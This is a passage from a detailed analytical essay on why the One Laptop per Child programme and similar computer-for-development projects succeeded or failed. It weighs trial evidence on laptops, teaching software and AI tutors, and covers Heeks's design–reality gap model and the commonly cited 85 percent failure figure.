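Uruguay provided far more of the support the laptops required. Its government extended wireless internet across the country, so that 98 percent of children with an XO could go online at school. Families could post a broken laptop free of charge, take it to one of forty repair centres or wait for a mobile team to visit the school. Even so, in a 2010 survey, 27.4 percent of the laptops, or more than 100,000 machines, were out of use. In the schools with the poorest pupils, the figure was 33.7 percent.

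Birmingham's mayor, Larry Langford, wanted to give children the laptops and not interfere with how they used them. He and the city council pressed a reluctant school district to give one to every child in the first five grades, after a pilot of less than six weeks in a single school. Few teachers came to unpaid training. Nineteen months after the children received the laptops, visitors to one school found that only 40.3 percent of pupils had a working one with them. Almost all the others said theirs was broken.

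Teachers in Rwanda changed the programme to suit themselves. Fajebe, Best and Smyth (2013) held group discussions with them and reported that some schools did not let children take the laptops home. Some teachers wrongly believed they would have to pay for any losses. Many also saw themselves as the main users, and they researched topics and planned lessons on the laptops, even though OLPC had made the keyboards for children's hands. In his student thesis, *The Technology Trap*, Moss (2017) counts Rwanda as a moderate success and Uruguay as a full one, though he seems to mean mainly that both programmes grew beyond a pilot.

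These cases make it hard to blame execution alone. Birmingham came closest to Negroponte's idea of giving a child a connected laptop and walking away, and its programme collapsed. Uruguay and Paraguay Educa did better by paying for things that this idea left out. In the plan's defence, Birmingham broke OLPC's own principle of connection, since most of its classrooms had no internet. But none of the five principles required a repair budget or trained teachers, so a city could have followed all five and still ended up with broken laptops and teachers who ignored the machines.

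### What the comparison cannot show

The places that gave more support also had other advantages. Uruguay's national income was $12,600 per head, and 97.9 percent of its adults could read. A government that can run forty repair centres can probably run decent schools, and its pupils are more likely to have parents who can help them with homework. Moss attributes Uruguay's success to such national conditions rather than to OLPC's efforts. He adds that the new government wanted equal opportunities in education and that schools already taught in a way close to Papert's. If Uruguayan children did well with the XO, any of these advantages could be the reason.

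A lottery would have dealt with this problem, as it did in Peru, but nobody used one to decide which schools would get repairs or trainers.

Birmingham and Paraguay help a little to separate the effects of wealth and support. Birmingham was in a very rich country but gave its laptops almost no support, and they soon broke. Paraguay was poorer than Uruguay, yet Paraguay Educa had more than one full-time trainer per school. This suggests that support matters apart from wealth, though there are only two cases. Birmingham's pupils had also already been using other computers, so they may have had less reason to look after an XO.

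The best comparison is within Paraguay, before and after Paraguay Educa redesigned its training in December 2009 and hired its team of trainers. Warschauer and Ames report that classroom use then increased significantly. The town and the laptops stayed the same, so national wealth can't explain the rise. The rise may not have lasted, however. Ames reported in her later book that most teachers there soon gave up on teaching with the laptops. Even the schools' internet connection depended on a phone company's two-year donation.

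The figures for broken laptops are only roughly comparable. Uruguay's survey covered the whole country, while Birmingham's figure comes from one school and would leave out any working laptop that a child had left at home. The laptops also differed in age.

### Heavier use and better learning

Repairs and internet access made the laptops more usable but had less effect on lessons. In Uruguay, only 21.5 percent of teachers had pupils work on the XOs daily or almost daily, and 25 percent did so less than once a week. In Peru, where teachers got much less support, 40 percent of those who had had the laptops for more than two months said they used them at least three times a week. The surveys asked different questions, so Peruvian teachers may not have used the laptops more. But these figures don't suggest that Uruguay's repair centres changed what happened in class.

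Peru's figure was something of a decline from the 68.9 percent recorded among teachers who had had the laptops for less than two months. Warschauer and Ames write that pupils in more conventional school laptop programmes typically used the machines every day, for about two hours.

More use would not have guaranteed more learning. Pupils in Birmingham reported spending less computer time on research and homework than before the XOs arrived, and much more in chat rooms. Judged by hours of use alone, this chat time would have counted as a success. In a pilot in Haiti, many pupils avoided anything on the XO that confused them and kept to simple activities they already knew.

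In *Feel-good vs do-good AI* (Hindustan Times, February 2026), Iqbal Dhaliwal, who directs the research network J-PAL, calls this mistake the "engagement trap". He describes a WhatsApp chatbot for Kenyan entrepreneurs. About 85 percent of users interacted with it, but their profits and revenue did not seem to rise. He compares the enthusiasm for such tools with that for OLPC, which he thinks failed because nobody had worked out how it would fit with everything around it.

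When Warschauer and Ames wrote, no study had found that any OLPC programme measurably improved pupils' reading, writing, maths or science. The gains later reported in 27 Uruguayan schools came from a study with a weak design. We can therefore learn quite a lot from the five programmes about keeping laptops working, but very little about using them to teach.

### Software with a teaching plan

A trial in the Indian city of Vadodara had addressed that problem several years before the XO went on sale. The state government had given many schools computers that pupils hardly used. Pratham, an education charity, then provided supervisors and maths games that matched the curriculum. Fourth-graders played the games for two hours a week, two to a computer. Banerjee, Cole, Duflo and Linden (2007), in *Remedying Education*, found that maths scores rose by 0.35 standard deviations in the first year and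 0.47 in the second, which would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 68th. A year after the programme ended, the second gain had faded to about 0.1 standard deviations.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested tutoring without computers. Young women took pupils who had fallen behind out of class and taught them basic reading and arithmetic, which raised the whole class's average scores by 0.28 standard deviations. The computer games raised maths scores more, but they cost about $15 per pupil a year, compared with about $2 for the tutors, so tutoring was much more cost-effective.

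In Delhi, Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019) ran a lottery for free places at after-school centres. Winners could attend 90-minute sessions six days a week, with half of each session spent on software that adjusted to their level and half in a small group with a teaching assistant. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) puts the winners' gains after four and a half months at 0.37 standard deviations in maths and 0.23 in Hindi. Weaker pupils gained about as much as stronger ones, which counts against Toyama's claim that those who start with more will gain more.

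The pupils who lost the Delhi lottery got no extra lessons. The gain of 0.37 therefore combines the effects of the software, the assistant and several more hours of teaching a week, and the trial did not measure how much each contributed. This matters less in Vadodara, where one of the two weekly hours took place during the normal school day, so pupils had at most one extra hour a week.

Büchel and colleagues (2022) gave three groups of primary school classes in El Salvador the same number of additional maths lessons, so extra time could not explain any difference between them. One group had ordinary lessons with a teacher, another used maths software with only a supervisor in the room, and the third used the software with a teacher. Pupils who used the software learned more than those who had ordinary lessons, and having a teacher in the room added little.

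This supports part of Negroponte's case, that a machine might do better than a barely trained teacher. De Simone and colleagues note that the schools in El Salvador had poorly qualified teachers and pupils at very different levels. A machine did do better there, but it ran software that taught the maths curriculum, in scheduled lessons, with an adult present. Software might not have the same advantage where teachers are good. De Simone and colleagues also cite experiments in China that found benefits even when pupils used the software during regular school hours.

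Neither Indian programme gave children computers to keep, and the pupils in Vadodara shared theirs. Moss cites research from 2001 that found programmes with two pupils per computer often worked better than those with one each, at much lower cost. Individual ownership, which gave OLPC its name, therefore seems to have been unnecessary for these gains. Uruguay, which gave each primary pupil a laptop, later tried maths software of this kind. De Simone and colleagues cite an estimated gain of 0.2 standard deviations there, though not from a randomized trial. If the estimate is right, pupils with laptops alone had been learning a good deal less than they could have.

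### Whether the XO was too weak to teach

Technologists can draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same evidence. In *LLMersion* (September 2026), Guo, Tang and colleagues argue that OLPC failed because its laptops "could not run anything that taught". They propose an AI language tutor for home use and want to show that cheap laptops are now worth another try.

Guo and colleagues start from what a language teacher does, which is to read aloud, talk about the text, listen to the learner speak and correct the learner's writing. No program that fitted on an XO could do these things. The language model and speech software they describe take up less than 4 gigabytes in all and run offline on a laptop costing about $200, so they conclude that the last obstacle has gone.

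They are right about the XO's limits. It had 1 gigabyte of storage and struggled to run more than one program at once. Tutoring software that works offline would also have suited Peru, where most of the schools had no internet connection. Trials of maths software support their main point, that a computer helps pupils more when it is set up to teach them something.

Guo and colleagues overstate what the Peruvian trial found. According to their abstract, it showed that children learn nothing from hardware without capable software. But Cristia and colleagues never varied the software in their trial, so a lack of trained teachers, or of several things at once, could explain the result equally well.

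Software also does not need to hold a conversation to teach. The maths games in Vadodara ran on ordinary computers from the early 2000s. Guo and colleagues themselves cite a meta-analysis in which language teaching with computers was at least as effective as teaching without them, and most of that software was far simpler than a language model. The XO could surely have run arithmetic exercises, but OLPC followed Papert and prioritized tools for exploring and making things. If the lack of teaching software held pupils back, much of the blame belongs to the plan.

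Better software would not have solved the problems of charging and repairing the laptops either. Guo and colleagues estimated that their tutor would cost about $245 over five years, with $227 for a new laptop and $18 for electricity. Their estimate leaves out repairs, as did Negroponte's figure of $20 per child per year. Replacing a single screen at the $65 price that Paraguayan families faced would raise the total by more than a quarter.

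Learners also have to keep going without anyone to make them. Guo and colleagues cite a study of a commercial language app in which 156 people began and 88 finished, and another in which already committed learners made most of the gains. A tutor that can talk might hold people's attention better, but nobody has tested this one. Guo and colleagues claim no learning outcomes. They have written a questionnaire for users but have not given it to anyone, and they leave a controlled trial for later.

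### An AI tutor in Nigeria

The World Bank has tested an AI tutor in the kind of school such tools are supposed to help. In June and July 2024, De Simone and colleagues ran an after-school English programme in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Pupils aged about 15 practised with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. About half of those eligible asked to join, and a lottery decided who got a place. Those selected could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks, working in pairs at a shared computer.

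Pupils who won a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test. That figure slightly overstates the gain in English, because the test also had questions about AI and digital skills, which the sessions were bound to help with. The gain on the English questions was about 0.23. On the schools' own English exam, which covered the whole year's work, it was 0.21. The exam result is more convincing because the schools ran the exam independently. All three gains are well above 0.10, the median in a review of education trials in low- and middle-income countries.

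The trial has the same weakness as the one in Delhi. Pupils who lost the lottery had no extra sessions, so those who won a place got up to 18 more hours of English. A teacher with a textbook might have achieved as much or more in that time. The trial shows that the programme as a whole helped, but not whether the chatbot contributed. A study in Ghana that De Simone and colleagues cite has a similar problem. Pupils who could use an AI maths tutor on a phone for an hour a week gained 0.36 standard deviations more than pupils without access.

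Many pupils in Benin City also never took the final test. Only 422 of the 657 lottery winners and 337 of the 671 losers took it, so 36 percent of winners and half of losers were missing. If the missing losers were mostly strong pupils, the programme would look more effective than it was. De Simone and colleagues recalculated the effect under cautious assumptions about who had dropped out, and it remained positive. San Martin and Sajid (2025), who checked the paper for the World Bank, reran its code and reproduced every result, which makes a calculation error unlikely but does not address the missing pupils. The result also depends heavily on one large school, Idia College. Without it, the overall gain falls from 0.31 to 0.16 and is only marginally significant.

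De Simone and colleagues also estimate that a full school year of sessions would raise scores by between 1.2 and 2.2 standard deviations. The higher figure would put an average pupil ahead of about 98 percent of the others. They assume that each additional day would help as much as each day in the first six weeks, which is hard to believe of any kind of teaching.

In Benin City, pupils with better marks beforehand gained more from the chatbot, as did those from better-off homes. De Simone and colleagues suggest that poorer pupils, some of whom had hardly used a computer before, needed time to get used to one. These unequal gains fit Toyama's thesis, but the Delhi result does not. The Delhi software chose exercises to suit each child's level, whereas the chatbot was more useful to pupils who could ask good questions, which may be why the stronger ones gained more.

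A chatbot can also make learning too easy. De Simone and colleagues describe an experiment in Türkiye in which a language model improved pupils' maths results but could harm their long-term learning if they relied on it too heavily. A version with instructions designed to protect learning did better. To reduce this risk, the team in Benin City wrote its opening prompts so that Copilot would act as a tutor and not simply supply answers.

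### The people behind the tools

The Nigerian programme relied on a lot of human work. Teachers took a three-day course, introduced each session with a prepared prompt and walked around the room to keep pupils on task. Monitors recorded attendance, power cuts and lost internet connections. The researchers chose only schools that already had computer labs, but many pupils still struggled to open an account in the first weeks. Someone using Guo and colleagues' tutor at home would not need an account or a connection, but would have no teacher to keep them on task.

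*Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines eight AI projects in education, health care, farming and law across seven countries. It draws on interviews with 17 people who had built the tools or deployed them. The paper concludes that human resources mattered more than technical expertise in making the tools safe and effective, and that institutions determined whether a project could grow beyond a pilot. It cites OLPC as an earlier case of untrained teachers and missing infrastructure.

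This testimony is useful, but the people interviewed had good reason to stress how much their own work mattered. Two of the four researchers had also helped to develop three of the tools, although they took no part in the interviews. None of the projects had a version with fewer staff for comparison, so the study shows that people did a great deal of work but not how much of that work was necessary.

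*Shiksha Copilot* (Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the eight in more detail, a lesson-planning tool of the same name for government schools in the Indian state of Karnataka. The study involved 1,043 teachers. The AI drafted a plan from the official textbook, one of 23 curators checked it, and the teacher then adapted it for the class. The English plans were reliable, but those in Kannada, the state's main language, needed extensive correction. Mentors from a local organization with 22 years' experience in public education trained the teachers and continued to help them. Teachers spent less time planning, felt less stress and moved towards lessons with more activities. The study was about teachers' work and doesn't show whether pupils learned more.

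OLPC's designers had hoped to get around weak schools. Shiksha Copilot's designers asked 29 teachers what they needed and built a tool to fit what schools already required of them, including the written lesson plans that officials demand as proof of preparation. Shiksha Copilot's aim is much more modest and probably more realistic.

The trial in El Salvador suggests that pupils using computers do not always need a good teacher in the room. With software that taught the subject well, a supervisor was nearly enough. That would make computers more promising for poor countries than Warschauer and Ames allowed in 2010, because supervisors are easier to find than qualified maths teachers. Even so, someone has to employ the supervisor and repair the computers. In Karnataka, the AI tool drafted lessons quickly, but a shortage of teachers and the burden of paperwork limited how far teaching could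 change. In an essay quoted in *AI is not a magic wand and it won't fix your problems*, Dennison and Vashistha, two of the researchers who studied the tool, have since argued that AI often treats the symptoms of such problems without addressing the causes.

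## How the project's goals were redefined

The laptops may have been worth paying for even where they did not raise test scores. OLPC and its supporters have suggested other benefits, including better attendance, a love of learning, computer skills and cheaper laptops for everyone. How much these benefits count in the project's favour depends partly on when people first called them goals.

### What OLPC said it was for

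In 2005 Negroponte said at the Carnegie Council that One Laptop per Child was "really an education project; not a laptop project". He wanted children to discover how learning works by programming computers, which he thought more useful than memorizing facts for a grade.

On its *Mission* page, which is undated but carries readers' comments from January 2007, OLPC described how it wanted to be judged. The main measure was "knowledge capital", which roughly meant curiosity, a passion for knowledge and knowing how to learn. Test scores and years in school were "secondary". OLPC also told evaluators to ask about truancy, enrolment and "full inclusion" in a digital world.

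By 2008 some people close to the project thought its only goal was to deliver laptops. Ivan Krstić, who had led OLPC's work on security, wrote that he quit when Negroponte told him that learning "was never part of the mission" and that the mission had always been to get out as many laptops as possible. OLPC News' *Ivan Krstić* quotes him adding that, in Negroponte's view, it would be presumptuous to say anything about learning. In *Ivan's latest blog entry on OLPC*, a correspondent in Peru signing as info at olpc-peru.info (2008) replied that the goal there was to be able to say "we have installed 240,000 laptops".

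Krstić admitted he was angry, and he was reporting a private conversation. Negroponte said the opposite in public, telling reporters after Intel left the project, "It's not about selling laptops" (Xconomy, *School is Boring*). In the private conversation, he may have meant only that OLPC should not tell countries how their children ought to learn. Even so, a project that leaves learning to others and counts laptops will tend to judge its success by the number of laptops.

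In December 2009 Big Think asked Negroponte what evidence there was that OLPC was working. He cited falling truancy, children who taught their parents to read, and "the passion that children have for learning". Later in the interview he took credit for netbooks. By November 2011 OLPC's official mission, as Cristia and colleagues quote it, was to create educational opportunities for the world's poorest children through "collaborative, joyful, self-empowered learning".

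The figures for computer skills came from two teams of economists, Beuermann and colleagues (2015) and Cueto and colleagues (2025). Neither claimed that better computer skills had been the project's goal.

Most of OLPC's later measures appear in its documents by about 2007, so it did not simply drop one goal and adopt another. The evidence Negroponte offered changed more. He had promised to change how children learn, but by 2009 his best evidence was school attendance.

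### Whether truancy dropped to zero

Negroponte was making the truancy claim before the XO existed. In his Carnegie Council lecture, he said that truancy had dropped "to almost zero" in the grades where the US state of Maine had been giving pupils Apple laptops since 2002. Four years later he told Big Think that "everywhere we go, truancy drops to zero", even in places where it had been as high as 30 percent. He thought children left school mostly out of boredom, and much less often because their families needed them to work.

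He named no schools and made no comparison with schools that had no laptops. He said that, as best he could tell, all the children in experiments from eight or nine years earlier were still in school. He probably had the Cambodian villages in mind, at least in part. But his family had paid for schools there as well as laptops, so the new schools could also explain why the children attended.

Kraemer and colleagues note in *One Laptop Per Child* that pilots in about half a dozen countries had also reported higher enrolment and fewer absences, but that many of the evaluations were neither independent nor systematic. A school's enrolment can also rise without any more children going to school. If a school with 100 pupils gets laptops and ten children transfer to it from the next village, its enrolment rises by 10 percent, but the total number of children in school stays the same. This may have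 happened, since OLPC itself wrote that many families had moved to places with laptop programmes.

The first rural trial in Peru largely avoided this problem, because the villages were so isolated that changing schools was difficult. Cristia and colleagues found no significant effect on enrolment after 15 months, but this alone proves little because nearly all the children were already enrolled. They also found no significant effect on attendance, which is a better test because enrolled children can still skip school. If few pupils had been missing lessons to begin with, the researchers could have overlooked a small improvement, but a fall in truancy from 30 percent to zero would have been very hard to miss.

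The trial also counts against Negroponte's explanation that laptops kept children in school by making it less boring. If he were right, pupils should have become keener to attend, but their answers to a motivation questionnaire showed no significant change. In the longer trial, Cueto and colleagues did not find that more pupils finished school.

The claim that truancy dropped to zero everywhere does not hold in Peru, the country that bought the most XOs, unless truancy in the trial's schools was already close to zero. If it was, the laptops were not the cause. Truancy may still have fallen in some places, particularly in the first weeks, when the laptops were new.

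### The dispute over test scores

Rachel Glennerster, then the director of J-PAL, was also on the panel when Toyama debated Negroponte in December 2010. According to MIT News' *Tech support?*, she said that researchers had offered to run trials of OLPC, but the project turned them down, saying that they would only study test scores and did not see that the laptops were "transformative". When an audience member asked Negroponte whether he would let J-PAL evaluate the project, he answered that the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank had already assessed it favourably. The Inter-American Development Bank's researchers had finished collecting data for the first Peruvian trial only the month before. They published their results in February 2012 and reported no effect on mathematics or language.

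Supporters can object that raising test scores was never the founders' goal, only the evaluators'. This objection has considerable merit. OLPC's *Mission* page describes a child who learns to read but hates it so much that he refuses to do it. He may test well, but OLPC counts him as a failure of the school system. A test for second-graders also can't show whether a child keeps working on a program that won't run. And OLPC seems to have written the page years before the first trial results came out, so this was not an excuse made up afterwards.

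But the founders also promised gains in skills that ordinary tests measure, such as reading, so they could not reasonably dismiss a reading test. The same page says that computers had improved learning in every discipline, including "basic literacy, reading, writing", and it tells evaluators to ask whether children with laptops do better in school than children without them. At the Carnegie Council, a man who had run computer classes in West Philadelphia told Negroponte that his pupils could use the software but could not write. Negroponte replied that reading and writing would come once children had a use for them, such as email. According to Ames (2021), Negroponte spent 2006 and 2007 telling unconfirmed stories of children who had used laptops to learn English and to teach their parents to read.

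The objection also rests on a confusion between a randomised trial and a test. The lottery determines only who gets a laptop, and researchers can then measure whatever they like. OLPC could have given J-PAL its own list of questions. In 2014 or later, a volunteer still complained on the OLPC wiki that standard methods ignored attendance, dropping out and self-esteem in poor countries. By then Cristia and colleagues had measured attendance, motivation and pupils' confidence in their schoolwork, and found no improvement in any of them.

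### Revision or retreat

People who run a project are entitled to change its goals. A charity that teaches reading might discover that many of its pupils can't see the page, and sensibly start handing out glasses. A new goal can also be a way to avoid admitting failure, though. Three questions help to separate the two:

1. Did the project state the new goal before it had the results? If not, it may have picked whichever number came out well.
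2. Could the project have failed to meet the goal? Some goals are met as soon as the product arrives.
3. Did the people it served choose the goal? Otherwise the organizers can choose one that suits themselves.

A goal that is added late can still be tested fairly on data collected afterwards. Negroponte made his truancy claim in 2009, so the data the Peruvian researchers collected in 2010 were a fair test of it. The claim failed that test in Peru.

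Teaching computer skills was not a central goal of OLPC at first. The project had called it a "peripheral activity" that belonged to the school computer labs it wanted to replace, though one reader commented on the same page that such skills could help children out of poverty. Children who use an XO will almost certainly get better at using it, so that improvement shows little about whether the project worked. Skill with ordinary computers and the internet was a better test, and the gains in Peru were small or undetectable. Nobody seems to have asked the children or their parents what they wanted, but some governments had insisted on Windows. Kraemer and colleagues suggest that officials may have wanted pupils to learn on the systems they would use at work. These governments did value computer skills, but the XO's own software was poorly suited to teaching the skills they wanted.

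Negroponte had welcomed the prospect of cheap commercial laptops before netbooks appeared. After someone warned him that Microsoft might build its own $100 laptop, he told the Carnegie Council in 2005, "What better news on the planet could there be?" In 2009 he told Big Think that netbooks made up 30 percent of the laptop market. He compared himself to someone who had built an electric car and then seen a third of all cars turn electric, although he also complained that commercial rivals had fought OLPC behind its back.

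This goal could have failed too, since the computer industry might have ignored the XO. But most of the people who gained were not those OLPC had set out to serve. Kraemer and colleagues point out that netbook makers wanted city customers in both rich and poor countries, and could not profitably reach millions of the poorest children. Ames is also cautious about a later claim that OLPC led the way to Chromebooks, the cheap laptops now common in American schools. In an interview with Young (2019), in *What Happened to the '$100 Laptop'?*, she said that Chromebooks depended on cloud computing, although OLPC had probably helped to popularize the idea of a computer for every pupil. Cheap laptops are a useful by-product, but they are not a substitute for the education that OLPC promised.

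Digital inclusion means that people who would otherwise lack computers and the internet can get and use them. Of these goals, it has the best claim to be legitimate. OLPC had listed it among the things to evaluate, and Uruguay's government gave it as an aim of its own programme. Uruguay also moved quickly to give every primary pupil a laptop and put the internet in schools, which suggests that wide access was an early priority and not a fallback after disappointing results. An elected government has a better right than a laboratory in Massachusetts to choose a goal for its country's children. According to Negroponte, Uruguay's president announced that the laptops would be his legacy, so voters knew they could judge him on the programme.

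If inclusion means owning a laptop, Uruguay's programme succeeded once the government had handed them all out, even if pupils could not use them. The programme partly failed if inclusion means being able to use one. By 2010 many of the laptops were out of use, most often in the schools with the poorest pupils, who most needed inclusion.

Even where the laptops worked, inclusion brought mixed benefits. Ames told Young that fewer than 10 percent of Paraguayans had a computer when the first XOs arrived there in 2009. The laptops gave children some direct experience of computers, and many families felt honoured to receive them, but she thinks these benefits might have come within a few years anyway. She also objected to the advertising. Nestlé, for example, paid a Uruguayan company to make Nestlé-themed games for the XO.

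### A fair test of the founders' own goal

Explaining Papert's theory to Big Think, Negroponte said that a computer program never works the first time, so a child who writes one has to find the mistake, correct it and try again. Papert thought this came very close to learning about learning. If he was right, children who had done a lot of it should be better at learning other things too, and researchers could have tested whether they were.

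A fair test would give children in laptop schools and comparison schools an unfamiliar task with a mistake in it, such as directions that lead to the wrong place on a map. Researchers would record whether the children found the mistake and how long they kept trying. A second task of the same kind would show who had learned more from the first. Neither task should involve a computer, which would give the children with laptops an advantage unrelated to learning. Over several years, researchers would also check whether the children read books or started projects that nobody had set them. A reading test for parents could check Negroponte's claim that as many as half of the children in remote Peruvian villages were teaching their parents to read and write.

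No trial of the XO seems to have done this. Cristia and colleagues came closest, but their questionnaire asked about motivation to attend school and do homework, which a curious child may find boring. Their test of reasoning with unfamiliar patterns was more relevant, but neither their trial nor the longer one found a clear gain on it.

Even a proper test in Peru might not have settled whether Papert was right, because the pupils did so little programming. A poor result would have counted less against his theory that programming is good for children than against OLPC's assumption that children with laptops would take it up by themselves.

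Paraguay was a better place to test the theory. Ames told Henry Jenkins that when she returned in 2013, some of the keenest children had joined a Saturday programming club run by Paraguay Educa. If more children had applied than the club could take, it could have chosen among them by lottery and given every applicant the same tasks a year later. Comparing the children who got places with those who didn't would have shown whether programming changed how children learn.

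## Whether other digital development projects failed in the same way

OLPC became famous for failing, so it may be a poor guide to how such projects usually turn out. Governments and aid agencies had been putting computers into villages and ministries for years before the XO. Some of these projects failed much as OLPC did, some failed for different reasons, and a few worked very well.

### Computers in a wall

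The project most similar to OLPC is the Hole in the Wall, which also relied on children teaching themselves. According to the World Bank's *Searching for India's Hole in the Wall*, Sugata Mitra began it in 1999 by setting a computer with a joystick into a wall in a Delhi slum and watching through a video camera as children worked out how to use it. His kiosks spread across rural India and then, according to the newspaper The National, to Cambodia and seven African countries. Supporters suggested that the kiosks could be the key to "literacy and basic education" in remote regions, as the abstract of *Hope-in-the-Wall* puts it.

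Mitra's own evaluations supported a smaller claim, since they tested children's computer skills and not their reading. Mitra (2005), in *Self organising systems for mass computer literacy*, tested groups of children at 23 rural sites over nine months and concluded that children can learn to use computers and the internet on their own, whoever and wherever they are. Mitra, Dangwal and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of computing literacy on shared public computers*, described a similar study at 17 sites.

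Payal Arora, who studies how people use new media, came across two of the kiosks in the north Indian towns of Almora and Hawalbagh. The education blogger Donald Clark (2020) summarizes what she found. Vandals had damaged one, which closed within two months. The other was abandoned, and its main users had apparently been boys playing games. Nobody seemed to be responsible for either.

Two kiosks are too few to show how often this happened, but in an exchange published after Mitra and Arora had read each other's papers, Mitra conceded that the abandoned kiosk in Almora was not an isolated case. He also accepted that indifferent institutions could leave a kiosk with nobody to look after it, and wrote, "We need a solution to this." But he had deliberately kept teachers out because he thought they would dictate what the children learned and defeat the purpose of the project. The design therefore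 gave the school little reason to look after a kiosk in a playground, although it was the obvious body to do so.

*Hope-in-the-Wall* (Arora, 2010) therefore separates the idea of the kiosk from the kiosk as an institution. Mitra could be right that children explore more boldly without a teacher, and the kiosk could still close because nobody repairs it. His later project, the School in the Cloud, added more support, including what Clark describes as curated search tools and online helpers, known as "grannies", who talk to the children over Skype. *The School in the Cloud project* (Mitra, Dangwal and Roy, 2025) revisits the sites to examine whether they survived the end of their funding, the question the Almora kiosk had raised.

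### Kiosks, telecentres and village phones

A telecentre is a public place, often run by a charity or local council, where people who own no computer can use one. Its staff can also help visitors who can't read a form or use a keyboard. Richard Heeks, who studies information technology in developing countries at the University of Manchester, thinks most Africans would need such helpers to benefit from online government. Without them, a public computer can lose its users quickly. In *eGovernment in Africa*, Heeks (2003) describes how South Africa's government put touch-screen kiosks in remote villages in North-West Province. Villagers welcomed the kiosks at first, but they carried little local or updated information and let people do little with it. People therefore stopped using them, and the government removed them within a year.

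Telecentres with staff can still run into political problems. TechChange, which trains people in technology for development, summarizes research by Braathen, Attwood and May on telecentres run by charities in South Africa. The problems differed between telecentres even where local conditions were similar, which makes it hard to write a policy that would prevent such problems.

Village phones failed partly because phone companies solved the problem they were meant to solve. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for private investment, supported village phone operators in several countries to bring phone services to people without them. The scheme widened access, but its use then declined. The Bank's evaluators attributed the decline to a lack of innovation and the spread of ordinary mobile coverage into more remote areas.

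Two larger schemes ended for political reasons. Thailand's government promised tablets to first-graders in the 2011 election campaign and began handing them out in 2012, but the military government that took power in 2014 cancelled the programme. Facebook's Free Basics let people open a selection of websites on their phones without paying for data. Indian critics objected to Facebook deciding which sites poor people could see for free. In February 2016 India's telecoms regulator banned operators from charging different prices for different content, which ended Free Basics there. We can't judge from either decision whether pupils learned from the tablets or users gained from the free websites.

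The Almora kiosk failed much as many XOs did, because nobody was responsible for keeping it running. The South African kiosks also resemble the XO, because people had working machines but not enough reason to use them. Village phones and Free Basics resemble the XO less.

### The gap between design and reality

Heeks's general explanation for such failures is the design–reality gap, the difference between the conditions a design assumes and the actual conditions where people will use it. He argues that the larger the gap, the more likely the project is to fail. He measures the gap along seven dimensions and suggests rating each one low, medium or high.

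Two of Heeks's cases illustrate the dimensions. One is a scientific information system meant to help an East African fisheries ministry make strategic decisions. The other is an intranet, or internal website, for Johannesburg's city council. A dash marks a dimension that Heeks does not discuss for that case.

| Dimension | Fisheries ministry (failed) | Johannesburg council (succeeded) |
|---|---|---|
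| Information | The design assumed that officials valued formal data, but they relied on informal information and gut feeling | The intranet carried what its users wanted to know |
| Technology | – | The council already had most of the equipment |
| Processes | The design assumed structured, rational decisions, but real ones were personal and often political | – |
| Objectives and values | The designers valued rules and logic, while the ministry ran on self-interest and hidden agendas | The project suited the political aims of senior councillors |
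| Staffing and skills | – | The developers had the skills the work required |
| Management systems and structures | The design relied on structures for strategic decisions that did not exist | – |
| Other resources, such as time and money | – | The council built it cheaply, in stages and without a pressing deadline |

The fisheries system did produce its information, and the decision-makers ignored it. A technician would have found nothing to repair.

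Heeks does not recommend closing the gap between design and reality completely, because governments buy these systems to bring about change, and a system that matched its surroundings exactly would bring about none. A project that aims for a larger improvement therefore has to accept a higher risk of failure. Negroponte accepted an enormous gap in the hope of an enormous gain, which on Heeks's account was more a gamble than a simple mistake.

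The model is most useful for finding assumptions that nobody had noticed. One example is the assumption that a government saves money by replacing clerks with computers, which may be true in rich countries. Heeks reports that average public-sector wages in Africa could be a tenth or less of Western ones, while computing cost two to three times as much. Relative to a clerk's wages, a computer could therefore be at least 20 times as expensive as in the West, and a ministry could lose money on a system even if it was installed perfectly.

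The model is less helpful when somebody wants the system to fail. A city government in southern Africa introduced a computer system for land licences but never used it, largely because powerful people were profiting from the old arrangement. Heeks would count this as a gap in objectives and values. But the only way to close it was to let those people keep profiting, so fitting the design to local conditions would have defeated the purpose of the project.

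It is also easy to find a gap after a project has failed. Kissaka, an engineer at the University of Dar es Salaam, used Heeks's model in a later literature review that lists 18 causes of failure in government systems and 181 root causes behind them. Almost any project, even a successful one, must have had a few of these. In *The Origins of Failure*, Masiero raises the opposite problem, that a system can seem to match its users' view of reality and still disappoint the people who matter most to it. As with the warning signs of solutionism, a fair test would need projects to be rated before their results were known. This should be possible, since Heeks offers the model in *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* as a step-by-step way to spot risks in advance.

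### Where the 85 percent comes from

People who write about this subject often repeat that 85 percent of such projects fail. The number comes from Heeks's estimates for government computer projects in developing countries, which *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014) quotes:

- 35 percent are total failures, which nobody ever put into use or which their owners abandoned at once.
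- 50 percent are partial failures, which missed major goals or had significant bad side effects.
- 15 percent are successes.

These are estimates, and the evidence Heeks set out in *eGovernment in Africa* is thin, as he acknowledged. He relied on two general overviews and a handful of studies covering several cases each. One study found that almost all of the public-sector computer projects the World Bank had funded in Africa were partial failures, often because they did not last. Another looked at personnel systems in three African governments and found that none of the systems met its stated objectives. His own survey of 11 African projects found two total failures, nine partial failures and no successes. He complained that even aid donors rarely seemed to produce evaluation reports.

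The 15 percent success rate can't have come from those 11 projects alone, since none of them succeeded, but the two figures are compatible. If 15 percent of all projects succeed, a random sample of 11 will contain no successes about one time in six. That result would also be unsurprising if the true success rate were 5 percent or 20 percent, and the 11 projects were not a random sample.

The definitions also make success difficult. A project succeeds only if most of the groups involved achieve their main goals and it has no seriously bad side effects. Heeks gives the example of a new accounts and personnel system at Ghana's Volta River Authority. Most managers in the finance department were pleased with it, but some junior staff resented it and refused to use it, so he counts it as a partial failure. By this standard, many office reorganizations in rich countries are partial failures too.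 Most of the projects in the "85 percent fail" figure may have done some good, so the figure doesn't mean that 85 percent were wasted.

### What the World Bank found in its own projects

The best figures come from *Capturing Technology for Development* (2011), by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, which reports directly to the Bank's board. The report reviewed work in information and communication technology from the financial years 2003 to 2010, when the Bank, the IFC and the Bank's insurance agency together put $4.2 billion into the sector. About 1,300 other Bank projects, in fields such as health and education, also included some technology.

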